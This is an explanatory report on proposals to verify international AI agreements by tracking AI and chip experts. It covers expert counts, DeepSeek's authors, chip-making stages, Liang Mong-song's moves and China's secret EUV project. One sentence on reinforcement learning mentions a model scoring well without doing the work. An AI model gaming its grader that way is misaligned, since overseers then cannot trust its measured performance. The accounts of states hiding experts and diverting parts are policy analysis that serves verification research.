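# Tracking AI and chip experts to detect covert national AI projects

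## What is being proposed, and why people are watched as well as chips

Tracking AI and chip experts is a proposed way to find out whether a country is building advanced AI in secret. It is one of a group of proposals in which rival states, usually the United States and China, agree to halt or limit work on frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Each side would worry that the other had signed the agreement, closed its well-known laboratories and continued the work at a secret site. That would be a covert national project, meaning AI or chip development that a government runs or shelters in secret, in breach of an agreement it has joined. Such a project would need AI and chip experts, so tracking them might reveal it.

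Washington and Beijing have not agreed to any such halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judged that neither government was worried enough to do so as of mid-2025, but they wrote a full draft treaty so that one would be ready. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants states to stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

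States would be tempted to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that whoever develops a powerful system gets most of the gains, while the catastrophic risks fall on everyone. A state that thinks the risks are small may therefore break the agreement even if it would rather all sides kept it. They plan for an opponent that spends billions of dollars on the project and perhaps billions more on hiding it.

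### What there is to check

Verification covers the methods by which one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is keeping it. How much verification a treaty needs depends on what a party could gain by cheating. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues recall that states held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators had solved the verification problem. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If frontier AI matters as much as the people drafting these treaties believe, it needs at least as much verification as chemical weapons do, and perhaps far more.

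Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms (the code and methods that turn data into a working model) and computing power, or "compute". People still do or guide the work that supplies all three. Compute is by far the easiest input to police because it consists of physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making their main processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories use. Scher and colleagues concede that China is developing its own supply chain, but production still depends on a few companies.

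The usual plan is to track chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, probably only a small fraction of them hold AI chips, and engineers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work repeats this recommendation.

Under the draft treaty, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

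### The gap that chip tracking leaves

Some of the gap comes from poor record-keeping. Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone proposed registering them, and a state might also make new ones in secret. Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still have a problem, because the amount of compute required for a dangerous model keeps falling.

Scher and colleagues put the historical rate of algorithmic progress at about a factor of three a year, meaning that developers can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the operations. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, which is the treaty's ban threshold, would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and a run of that size needs no permission. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut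 the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. This is why they would limit research as well as hardware. In what follows, restricted research means AI or chip research that the agreement forbids.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much hardware that research takes. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations spent on developing it and the speed of the hardware involved. He then counted how many could still have been developed under a cap on either one. Half could have been developed with hardware capped at eight H100s. Half could also have been developed with total operations capped at the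 amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to sixteen chips in an unmonitored room, twice the eight discussed here. A group could therefore have fully complied with the chip rules and still had the hardware for half of those innovations, for perhaps $250,000. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

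The finding has limits. The "half" figure gives a minor tweak the same weight as a breakthrough. The catalogue covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later stages, including the methods that produce reasoning models. Both models date from 2024. Barnett also found that, among the innovations that used significant resources, requirements doubled every year, which suggests that a fixed cap would restrict resource-intensive research more over time. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably have found ways to run their experiments with less compute, which a study of what people did with plentiful chips can't show.

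A more serious objection is that finding out which ideas work takes a lot of compute. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, as Scher himself notes. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to separate innovations that help mainly at great scale from those that help at any size. They measured "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which compute would have to increase to get the same result without the innovation. In tests with nanoGPT models, which are small by design, the innovations that help at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and which developers still use. Progress with little compute is therefore possible, but experiments on small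 models don't show how far someone could get without ever running a large one.

A covert project could do much of its research out of sight, but it would eventually need thousands of chips to turn that research into a frontier model, and chip tracking could detect it then. Worryingly, chip tracking might not catch a project whose research is about how to manage with fewer chips. In either case, inspectors would find very little at the early stage except the people doing the research.

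Chip research raises the same problem. A more efficient chip draws less power for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide, and a new way of making chips could avoid the need for the monitored factories. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on AI chips too, which makes chip engineers worth tracking as well as AI researchers.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, the state or international body that checks compliance would track experts whose skills would materially help build a frontier model or an advanced AI chip. It would want to know where they work, in what field, and whether any have dropped out of view.

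In the draft treaty this appears in Article IX. Each country would give a domestic agency the job of knowing the researchers who work close to restricted topics, telling them where the line runs and punishing those who cross it. An international technical body would then check on the countries. Its options include:

- interviews with people who used to do restricted research or now work near it, conducted by the United States and China, with the researcher's home state allowed to oversee them
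- monitoring of the employment status of the same people
- American and Chinese auditors stationed inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for employment monitoring, the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. They think something similar may be feasible for AI because the pool of experts is small, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people. Monitoring chip engineers is optional. States could monitor them individually, but it would be cheaper to monitor the companies, since no small group of engineers is going to build an advanced chip factory by itself.

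The proposal contains little detail. Employment monitoring is mentioned in one line, in a list of things the technical body "could" do, and the article does not specify who would keep the records or what would count as a warning sign.

In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on research. Eight of them are for covert projects, but tracking experts isn't listed separately. The closest is "intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets", which covers intercepted communications, financial records that might reveal hiring or chip rentals, and human sources close to the researchers. In a ranking he calls informal, Scher places it second, after whistleblowers, and puts interviews fourth. But someone has to identify the targets before an agency can watch them. A register, a maintained list of relevant experts with their employer, field and place of work, would identify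 them, and interviewers could also use it to decide whom to ask for.

### Three views of whether it would work

MIRI treats tracking people as a usable part of a system that relies mainly on tracking chips. When it answered the objection that states would cheat, it put chip supply chains and data centres first. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice a large effort with many researchers and many AI chips. They are much less confident that it would notice a handful of people pursuing some other route to machine intelligence on ordinary computers. Scher also guesses that a legal ban alone would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. It also applies poorly to a covert national project, because the government running the project can promise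 its staff that they won't be prosecuted at home.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification, three of which rely on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. States could start these three quickly because they need no new technology, whereas devices for monitoring chips still need years of development. But the paper lists "unclear effectiveness" for all three. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and it covers only projects that run thousands of chips for months. Projects of that size employ many people who might talk, unlike a group of a dozen theorists with eight chips, which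 the paper does not cover.

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about monitoring relevant people, which they write in a footnote is "likely infeasible and faces significant strategic problems". Their detailed objections concern the power that a state holds over its own staff. They would rather focus on hardware because, they argue, fully accounting for cutting-edge AI hardware is comparatively easy, while identifying everyone who could know a given fact is extremely difficult. The report states that its two dozen authors, who include Aaron Scher of MIRI, need not agree with every claim in it, so this shouldn't be read as their settled verdict.

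Much of the pessimism comes from a problem that all verification shares, which Harack and colleagues call the asymmetric burden of proof. A state can easily demonstrate that it has some AI capability, but proving that it lacks one is far harder. The same goes for people. A government can open a laboratory to visitors and give a convincing account of what that team does all day, but the visit can't show that there is no other team somewhere else, so an honest state and one that cheats carefully may look the same from outside.

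Inspectors base agreements on declarations, which give them something definite to check, and search separately for anything left undeclared. They also count inputs that exist in limited amounts. If they know how many AI chips exist and have accounted for nearly all of them, a secret project can be only as large as the remaining chips allow.

The same might be possible with experts, to a degree. Scher treats the pool as bounded for as long as humans rather than AI systems do most of the research, and even Harack and colleagues allow that the more skilled people a country puts into its declared chip production, the fewer it has left for a secret one. But chips come from a few factories and have specifications that define them, whereas universities and companies turn out new researchers every year in dozens of countries. Whether a given engineer could help build a frontier model is a matter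 of judgement, so a count of experts depends on who does the counting and whom they include.

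## Who can build a frontier model, and how many of them there are

A register of experts needs a rule for whom to include. "People who could build a frontier model" is difficult to apply because nobody builds one alone. Published estimates of how many people qualify range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions.

### The jobs, and which of them need a big cluster to learn

The pretraining team picks the network's design, the mix of training text and the settings that control how quickly the model learns. They test these choices on small models, use the results to predict how a large model will perform, and then train the large one on thousands of chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.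 Staff write the tasks and the graders, and have to notice when the model scores well without doing the work.

Data specialists collect, filter and increasingly generate the data for both stages. Cluster engineers split a model that is too big for one chip across thousands of them. They keep the chips exchanging results fast enough that few sit idle, and restart the run when hardware breaks, which happens often with so many chips. Evaluators test what the model can do, so the others know whether a change helped.

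People on a small team do more than one job. *K2-V2* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists the contributors to an openly documented language model by job. Twenty people fill all five technical teams, and one of them works in four. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from an overlapping group, with 11 people on pre-training data and 30 on data for the stages after pre-training. Running the computers may be the rarest job. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which covers a South Korean model with government funding, names 20 data engineers, 18 model engineers and only two people for computing infrastructure.

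Pretraining and cluster engineering depend most on experience at scale. A student with a few chips can learn to filter text, write tests or run reinforcement learning on a small model. But some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. People learn about both by working on big clusters, which few employers have. In a 2025 interview that Scher and colleagues cite, David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated that there are fewer than 150 people he would give "a giant dollar amount of compute" to build a frontier model. He seems to have had in mind people with the judgement that comes from this experience.

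### Counting outwards

Scher and colleagues say that many in the field consider "hundreds" of people critical to frontier AI. This is their smallest circle, and Luan's remark is the only evidence they give for it.

Scher and colleagues' next figure, about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, is better supported. They counted 2,708 names on the author lists of GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled that total to account for Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little about their staff to count, and for other companies that may also have suitable people.

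Looser definitions of AI expertise include many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, though that figure includes students and may count some people twice. Tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. That estimate relies on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a well-known online machine learning course.

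Scher and colleagues also give a figure of about a million for employees of the relevant hardware companies. These are largely different people from the AI researchers, and most people in either group couldn't do the other's work. The figure also includes every employee of each company, and more than half of them work for Samsung and Huawei, which make phones and many other products.

MIRI's papers differ on how many people to count. The 2025 draft treaty gives figures of "hundreds" and 5,000, while in 2026 Scher wrote of thousands or tens of thousands and called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

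Scher drew on the same 2025 figures, but the two estimates measure different things. The small number is roughly how many people progress depends on, and the large one is how many people's activities inspectors would want to know about. The large estimate, tens of thousands, falls between the 5,000 company staff and the 70,000 conference-goers, and it is not much more precise than that range.

Author lists are the best public evidence of a team's size. Baker and colleagues counted the names for GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. Scher and colleagues give only total counts for the 2025 models and DeepSeek-V3, with no separate count of core contributors. The 2026 figures come from the developers' own lists.

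| Model | Year | Core contributors | Everyone named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 85 | 287 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 2023 | 712 | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 222 | 529 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | not counted | 199 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | not counted | 470 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | not counted | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | not counted | 168 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | 2026 | not separated | 318 |
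| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 2026 | 39 | 52 |

Companies use different rules for crediting contributors. OpenAI listed 30 per cent of its GPT-4 contributors as "core", while Google DeepMind listed 57 per cent of its Gemini contributors that way. Researchers can also get different totals from the same list. Scher and colleagues count 559 names for Llama 3, more than Baker and colleagues do, perhaps because Baker and colleagues left out external collaborators. Differences in who gets credited may explain part of why the Chinese teams look smaller than the American ones.

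The lists also leave out some people, and Baker and colleagues mention product staff, suppliers' employees and the workers who build and maintain data centres. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure behind GPT-4 but did not name the division's engineers as contributors, so the best-known list may be missing some of the people with the scarcest skill. Even the names that do appear can be of little use. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 270 researchers and engineers, of whom ten have only initials for a first name and two share the name Yao Li.

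### Where they trained and where they work

The United States still attracts the largest share of elite AI researchers, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a team that mostly trained outside the United States. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the 223 people behind the company's first five papers. Only 24 per cent had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent one year there.

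Their Hoover Institution update of June 2026 covers seven papers and 356 authors. They found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5 per cent, had never worked or studied outside China. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. The 80 with any American affiliation had the most citations, and most of them now work in China.

An American agency could start with university and visa records for those 80. It would have much less information on the 145, and Johnston and Zegart could not establish any affiliation for the remaining 85 authors, nearly a quarter of the total. These people put their names on some of the most closely read AI papers in the world, so a covert project's staff would presumably be harder to trace.

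An agreement that tracked only American and Chinese experts would miss experts from other countries. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 core contributors, 38 of them at the South Korean company Upstage. A team of that size can train a large model, though this doesn't show that it could train a frontier model.

### Do a few hundred people matter most?

MIRI estimates that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps 33 per cent of its current rate, though it calls this an uncertain gut estimate. If that is right, developers would need more than twelve years to achieve the hundredfold saving in compute that takes a little over four years at the historical rate.

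Employers act as if individuals matter. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepSeek sought outside investment to stop rivals from poaching its researchers, even though it belongs to a hedge fund and isn't short of cash. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) claims that the field's main technical traditions go back to a small number of institutions and people. But the founders may not be needed to continue those traditions, since later researchers can read the papers.

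DeepSeek, founded in 2023, is the obvious counterexample. By early 2025 its R1 and V3 models had, according to Stanford HAI, challenged prevailing beliefs about America's advantage. A list of the world's 500 leading AI researchers drawn up in 2022 would probably have included few of the people who built them. But these people weren't beginners, since the 31 whom Johnston and Zegart call the "key team", who worked on all five early DeepSeek papers, averaged over 1,500 citations each. That average overstates the typical member's standing, because the median was about 700 and some of the citations were probably to DeepSeek's own work.

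In the update, 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number as appeared on all of the first five. These should be the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven must also have been on the first five. That fits a small, lasting core, although appearing on every paper is better evidence of long service than of importance.

TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's count of at least five core members who had left DeepSeek since mid-2025, from teams that included base models and reasoning. DeepSeek still released V4, but this doesn't show that the company could manage without the people who left, because the ten whom V4's contributor list marks as departed had worked on the model before leaving. The next model will be better evidence of whether it can.

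The guess about the top 500 is also about how much the whole world's progress would slow if all of those people stopped, which isn't what inspectors need to know. A covert project doesn't have to match the world's rate of progress. It can start from everything already published, and it might need only a few dozen people with experience of large training runs, whether or not they are famous. By MIRI's own figure, a third of the progress would continue without any of the 500.

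### How quickly new experts appear

No one seems to have measured how long it takes to turn a good engineer into someone who can help build a frontier model. DeepSeek's pool of authors grew by 133 in about a year, even though Johnston and Zegart had tightened their criteria for inclusion. Of the 30 people who prepared post-training data for K2-Horizon, 19 don't appear on the K2-V2 list. Teams can evidently absorb newcomers fast. But some of these people will have arrived with years of experience elsewhere, so the figures are better evidence of how teams hire than of how long it takes to train someone.

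Formal training programmes are small. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, has supported several hundred people since 2021, according to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026). The paper also describes a search for a larger pool of talent in IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people, using work trials lasting several days to test candidates. The search was meant to find staff for safety work, but a government could search the same firms for people to work on a secret project. Few of the people found in the paper's search would be on a list of conference speakers.

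A halt would make some skills harder to acquire. Under the draft treaty's ban on large training runs, newcomers would have no legal way to learn how such runs go wrong. The people who already know would be a fixed group, and a covert project would have to recruit some of them or learn from its own mistakes, which would take chips and time. Cluster engineering is a partial exception, because companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, where their engineers would still learn to keep thousands of chips working.

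### Choosing whom to watch

Suppose inspectors checked each person once a year, over 250 working days, and a covert project employed 150 people, slightly fewer than are on the Kimi K2 list. The table shows the workload for each circle and the share of the people watched who would be working on the project if all its staff came from that circle.

| People watched | Number | Checks per working day | Share in the covert project |
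|---|---|---|---|
| Critical researchers | 500 | 2 | 30% |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 20 | 3% |
| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | 280 | 0.2% |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 40,000 | 0.0015% |

Watching only the narrowest circle of experts is cheap, but it misses most of the staff of every leading laboratory, including many who have kept a large training run going. A government that knew who was on the list could recruit from the rest. Watching 5,000 people would cover far more of the necessary experience, and two large states could easily afford it. This wider list would still miss people who left the industry before the count, researchers in military laboratories who never publish, and staff at companies that don't name their contributors.

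Widening tracking to the conference circle adds more academics and students and takes fourteen times the work, but it may still miss engineers who run clusters and have never submitted a paper. If tracking covered ten million people, the verifying side would be monitoring a profession and would have almost no chance of telling a secret project from ordinary job changes.

The company circle is therefore the most sensible place to start. People who have worked on pretraining or large clusters should get the closest attention, even if they have written few papers. The figure of 5,000 is probably already too low, because DeepSeek's author list alone grew by 60 per cent between V3 and V4. The states would have to count again on the day they signed an agreement.

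## Who can design and make advanced chips

A state that broke an agreement and ran short of AI chips would also need chip engineers. The number would depend on whether it wanted to design a new chip or build a secret chip factory.

### How companies make an AI chip

Architects first decide what the chip should do well. An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, so they divide the silicon among arithmetic circuits, memory to keep data nearby, and links to other chips. They test these choices in software. Logic designers then describe the circuits in detail, using a language that resembles computer code.

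The next job is verification, which here means checking the chip's design, not compliance with a treaty. Engineers simulate the design to find mistakes, because a mistake found only after the chips are made can delay the project by months and cost millions of dollars. Layout engineers then decide where to put billions of transistors and the wires between them. Software does most of the placing, and the engineers adjust the layout where signals would arrive late or part of the chip would overheat.

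A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. TSMC runs foundries, as does SMIC, the largest foundry company in mainland China. An advanced wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. Process engineers develop the recipe for those steps and try to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. The industry names each generation of recipe by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more circuitry fits in the same area.

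In lithography, a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines draw finer patterns, and only ASML sells them. Each EUV machine fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and focuses the resulting light with mirrors that take months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but its EUV machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019.

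Other specialists make high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Packaging engineers mount the stacks beside the processor on a shared base. Heat can warp the parts, and one bad joint can ruin the expensive assembly.

Companies rarely publish team sizes by stage, so the figures below for design, memory and packaging are only rough orders of magnitude.

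| Stage | Specialists on a leading project | Time | What people learn mainly on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Tens | Up to a year | Which trade-offs will still suit AI models when the chip ships |
| Logic design | Hundreds | 1–2 years | How to write circuits that still run at full speed after layout |
| Verification | As many as logic design, or more | 1–2 years, alongside design | Where serious mistakes tend to hide |
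| Physical layout | A hundred or more | 6–12 months | How to fix heat and timing faults that the software can't |
| Fabrication | About 2,000 to develop new processes | 2 years or more per generation | How to trace a low yield to one step among a thousand |
| Lithography machines | Thousands | Nearly 20 years for the first EUV machines | How to keep the light source and mirrors working together |
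| Memory | Hundreds to thousands | 2–3 years per generation | How to stack very thin chips without breaking them |
| Packaging | Hundreds | 1–2 years for a new method | How to control heat and warping |

Documents cover more of the work of designing chips than of manufacturing them. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that an EUV machine is hard to build even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes teams of engineers with decades of experience. He added that companies are now digitizing this kind of knowledge for AI agents to use, which gives a thief more to copy. A covert project might then need fewer experienced engineers, but Lohn gives no example of anyone running a chip factory this way.

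### A secret design or a secret factory

A secret design project could need only a few hundred engineers with design software and some servers, working in one building for two or three years. Some teams are quicker. Google got its first AI chip, the TPU, from design into its data centres in 15 months, using a manufacturing process that was already old.

Chip designers would also be easy to hide. Engineers who design phone processors use the same software and largely the same skills as those who design AI chips. A lawful chip company could assign a hundred of them to a secret AI chip without changing anyone's employer, office or job title, so a register would not show the move. Their colleagues might not notice either. Huawei designs chips for both phones and AI, and Reuters reports that it keeps its semiconductor teams apart so that each doesn't know what the others are doing.

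But a design is only a set of files until someone manufactures it. If inspectors monitor every foundry, the files mainly help a state prepare to leave the agreement, because it could then start production two or three years sooner than if it had obeyed the rules. A state that already has a decent AI chip may not want a new design, since it can make more of the old chip without designers.

A secret production line is much harder. SMIC used more than 2,000 engineers to develop its recent processes, even with machines built by other companies. A factory also needs technicians to run it day and night, and regular deliveries of wafers, chemicals, gases and spare parts from suppliers who would have some idea what the goods were for. SMIC had 19,952 employees in 2025 and TSMC had 91,487. A covert line could be far smaller than either company, but it probably couldn't run with only a few hundred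 people. If the state couldn't get foreign machines, it would have to build those too, which would take thousands more engineers and perhaps another decade.

A country could cheat more cheaply by making extra chips on a declared production line and leaving them out of the records. Tracking people would do little to detect this, because everyone involved would be at their registered workplaces. Inspectors would have to count wafers.

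### Liang Mong-song's two moves

The best-documented case of an engineer moving between rival chipmakers is Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC for 17 years. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) reconstructs his first move from Taiwanese court verdicts. Liang left TSMC in 2009, saying he would teach at a university in Taiwan. Six months later he was a visiting professor in South Korea, at a university that belongs to the Samsung Group. Internet users soon found that he had a Samsung email address.

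TSMC's head of human resources wrote to Liang about the reports in May 2010. Liang denied working for Samsung. TSMC believed him and paid him more than NT$100 million for shares it had held back in case he joined a competitor. In July 2011, two months after the last payment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI division, part of its chip business.

TSMC sued late that year, and stronger evidence came out in court. Border records showed that Liang had spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea while teaching one three-hour course a week. A Korean law firm working for TSMC found that he had actually been teaching at Samsung's training institute, inside its factory complex, and that his ten "students" were experienced Samsung employees. Outside experts who took apart several generations of chips found that Samsung's 65nm chips resembled those of IBM, the original source of its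 technology, but that its next three generations looked increasingly like TSMC's.

That comparison couldn't show who had carried the knowledge or when, and five other TSMC people had gone with Liang. Taiwan's Supreme Court still barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The court also forbade him to disclose information about TSMC's research staff, which Samsung could have used to recruit more of them, according to *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. By then Samsung had already started mass-producing a new type of transistor, at least six months before TSMC.

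TSMC therefore had a good clue within about a year of Liang's departure but did not act on it effectively. Liang was travelling under his own name and had an innocent explanation that his old colleagues wanted to believe. Inspectors would also hear many innocent explanations, and most of them would be true.

His second move took weeks to notice. The Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes reported on 28 September 2017 that he had joined SMIC (*The SMIC ambition*, 2017). SMIC refused to confirm the report the next day, but announced him as co-chief executive on 16 October (SMIC, 2017).

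In a letter to the board, reproduced in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had completed five generations of technology, from 28nm to 7nm, in just over three years. He said an average company would need more than ten. He was threatening to resign at the time and had a strong incentive to present his record favorably. He also had help, as mainland chipmakers depended heavily on engineers hired from Taiwan, according to Fortune (2021). The South China Morning Post puts the number who had moved to the mainland in the hundreds.

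The 7nm process did exist, though. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* describes how the analysis firm took apart a Bitcoin-mining machine and found a chip that SMIC appeared to have made with this process. The chip was fairly simple, and TechInsights thought it might be a step towards a full 7nm process. Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* adds that the chips had been shipping since July 2021, about a year before outsiders identified them.

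News of the hire thus came almost four years before the chips shipped and nearly five before the teardown, but people in the industry failed to use this early warning. In December 2020, Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) reported that industry analysts thought SMIC's future almost certainly lay in older technology, because American sanctions were cutting off its equipment. Seven months later, SMIC was shipping 7nm chips. Outsiders could tell from Liang's job what SMIC was aiming for, but they misjudged whether it would succeed.

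### The lithography project in Shenzhen

Liang's employers announced that they had hired him, so China's effort to build its own EUV machine is a better guide to how a government hides its experts, although China has never agreed not to build one.

According to Reuters, former ASML engineers copied the company's machines in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by December 2025. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Much of this account comes from two anonymous people, though another source independently confirmed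 the false identities. The Chinese authorities did not comment.

The project favoured Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, since they had the knowledge and fewer obligations to an employer. They are also easy to lose track of, because no employer notices when they are away. European privacy laws limit how far ASML can follow its former staff, and lawsuits haven't helped much. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against an engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support. In a separate case, the company reported a former employee to the authorities for taking data (South China Morning Post, *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML says ex-employee in China stole proprietary tech*). Taiwan has gone further and used its national security law to protect TSMC's secrets (The New York Times, 2025).

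The recruitment in Shenzhen still left traces. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan, joined a state optics institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025, another institute advertised online for lithography researchers, with no cap on pay. A month later, Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting staff from Western high-tech companies.

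Reuters revealed the prototype in December 2025, when the programme was six years old. Someone with a list of ASML's former light source and optics experts could probably have spotted the pattern well before then. Intelligence agencies may well have done so, since the Reuters report shows only that outsiders knew by December 2025. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) mentions a prominent China watcher who considered the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch. That seems harsh, since many of the people involved had retired and the law restricted who could watch them.

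The list would have missed the around 100 recent graduates who take apart and rebuild components from lithography machines, because they had no careers to track. Reuters' sources describe the graduates' work as key to the effort, but also say that the copying would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, so the veterans would have been the right people to watch.

Watchers would have had plenty of time, since the Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028 and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Some outside experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex publicised its own EUV light source, with a claimed output of just over 15 watts, while a commercial machine needs about 500, according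 to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Jo's experts suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. A government hiding a breach would keep quiet, so the absence of announcements would not be reassuring.

### Watching machines, orders and software

ASML has much better records of its machines than of its former engineers. The US commerce secretary suggested that one of its EUV machines had reached China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML responded in 2026 by telling American officials it knew the location of all 340 it had ever made, including 26 no longer in use. Only ASML can transport the machines, and it monitors them online. Nobody has published evidence for the commerce secretary's claim, and the Dutch trade minister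 told parliament that the authorities had no enforcement action under way (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

Parts are much harder to track than whole machines. The Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ASML equipment and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. A Chinese auction site was selling old ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. ASML told Dutch journalists, in a reply quoted by Techzine, that some older, generic parts need no export licence. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese-built lithography machine uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the report is right, even parts with one maker and one authorised customer can be diverted.

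A covert factory might not need EUV machines. SMIC and Huawei make chips below 7nm on DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and produces more errors. China already has hundreds of DUV machines, and The Economist reports that some American experts think these machines could make millions of advanced chips. Inspectors would have to account for them too. ASML could help because it services the machines and supplies spare parts and software support, so its engineers would have a fair chance of noticing if one had moved.

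To counter secret chip design, Scher suggests working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell the main chip design software, to restrict it to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. He offers this as an idea to develop. A licence identifies the customer but not necessarily the chip, so a lawful company could design a secret chip on the same licences as its phone processors. A government might also use pirated or domestic software instead.

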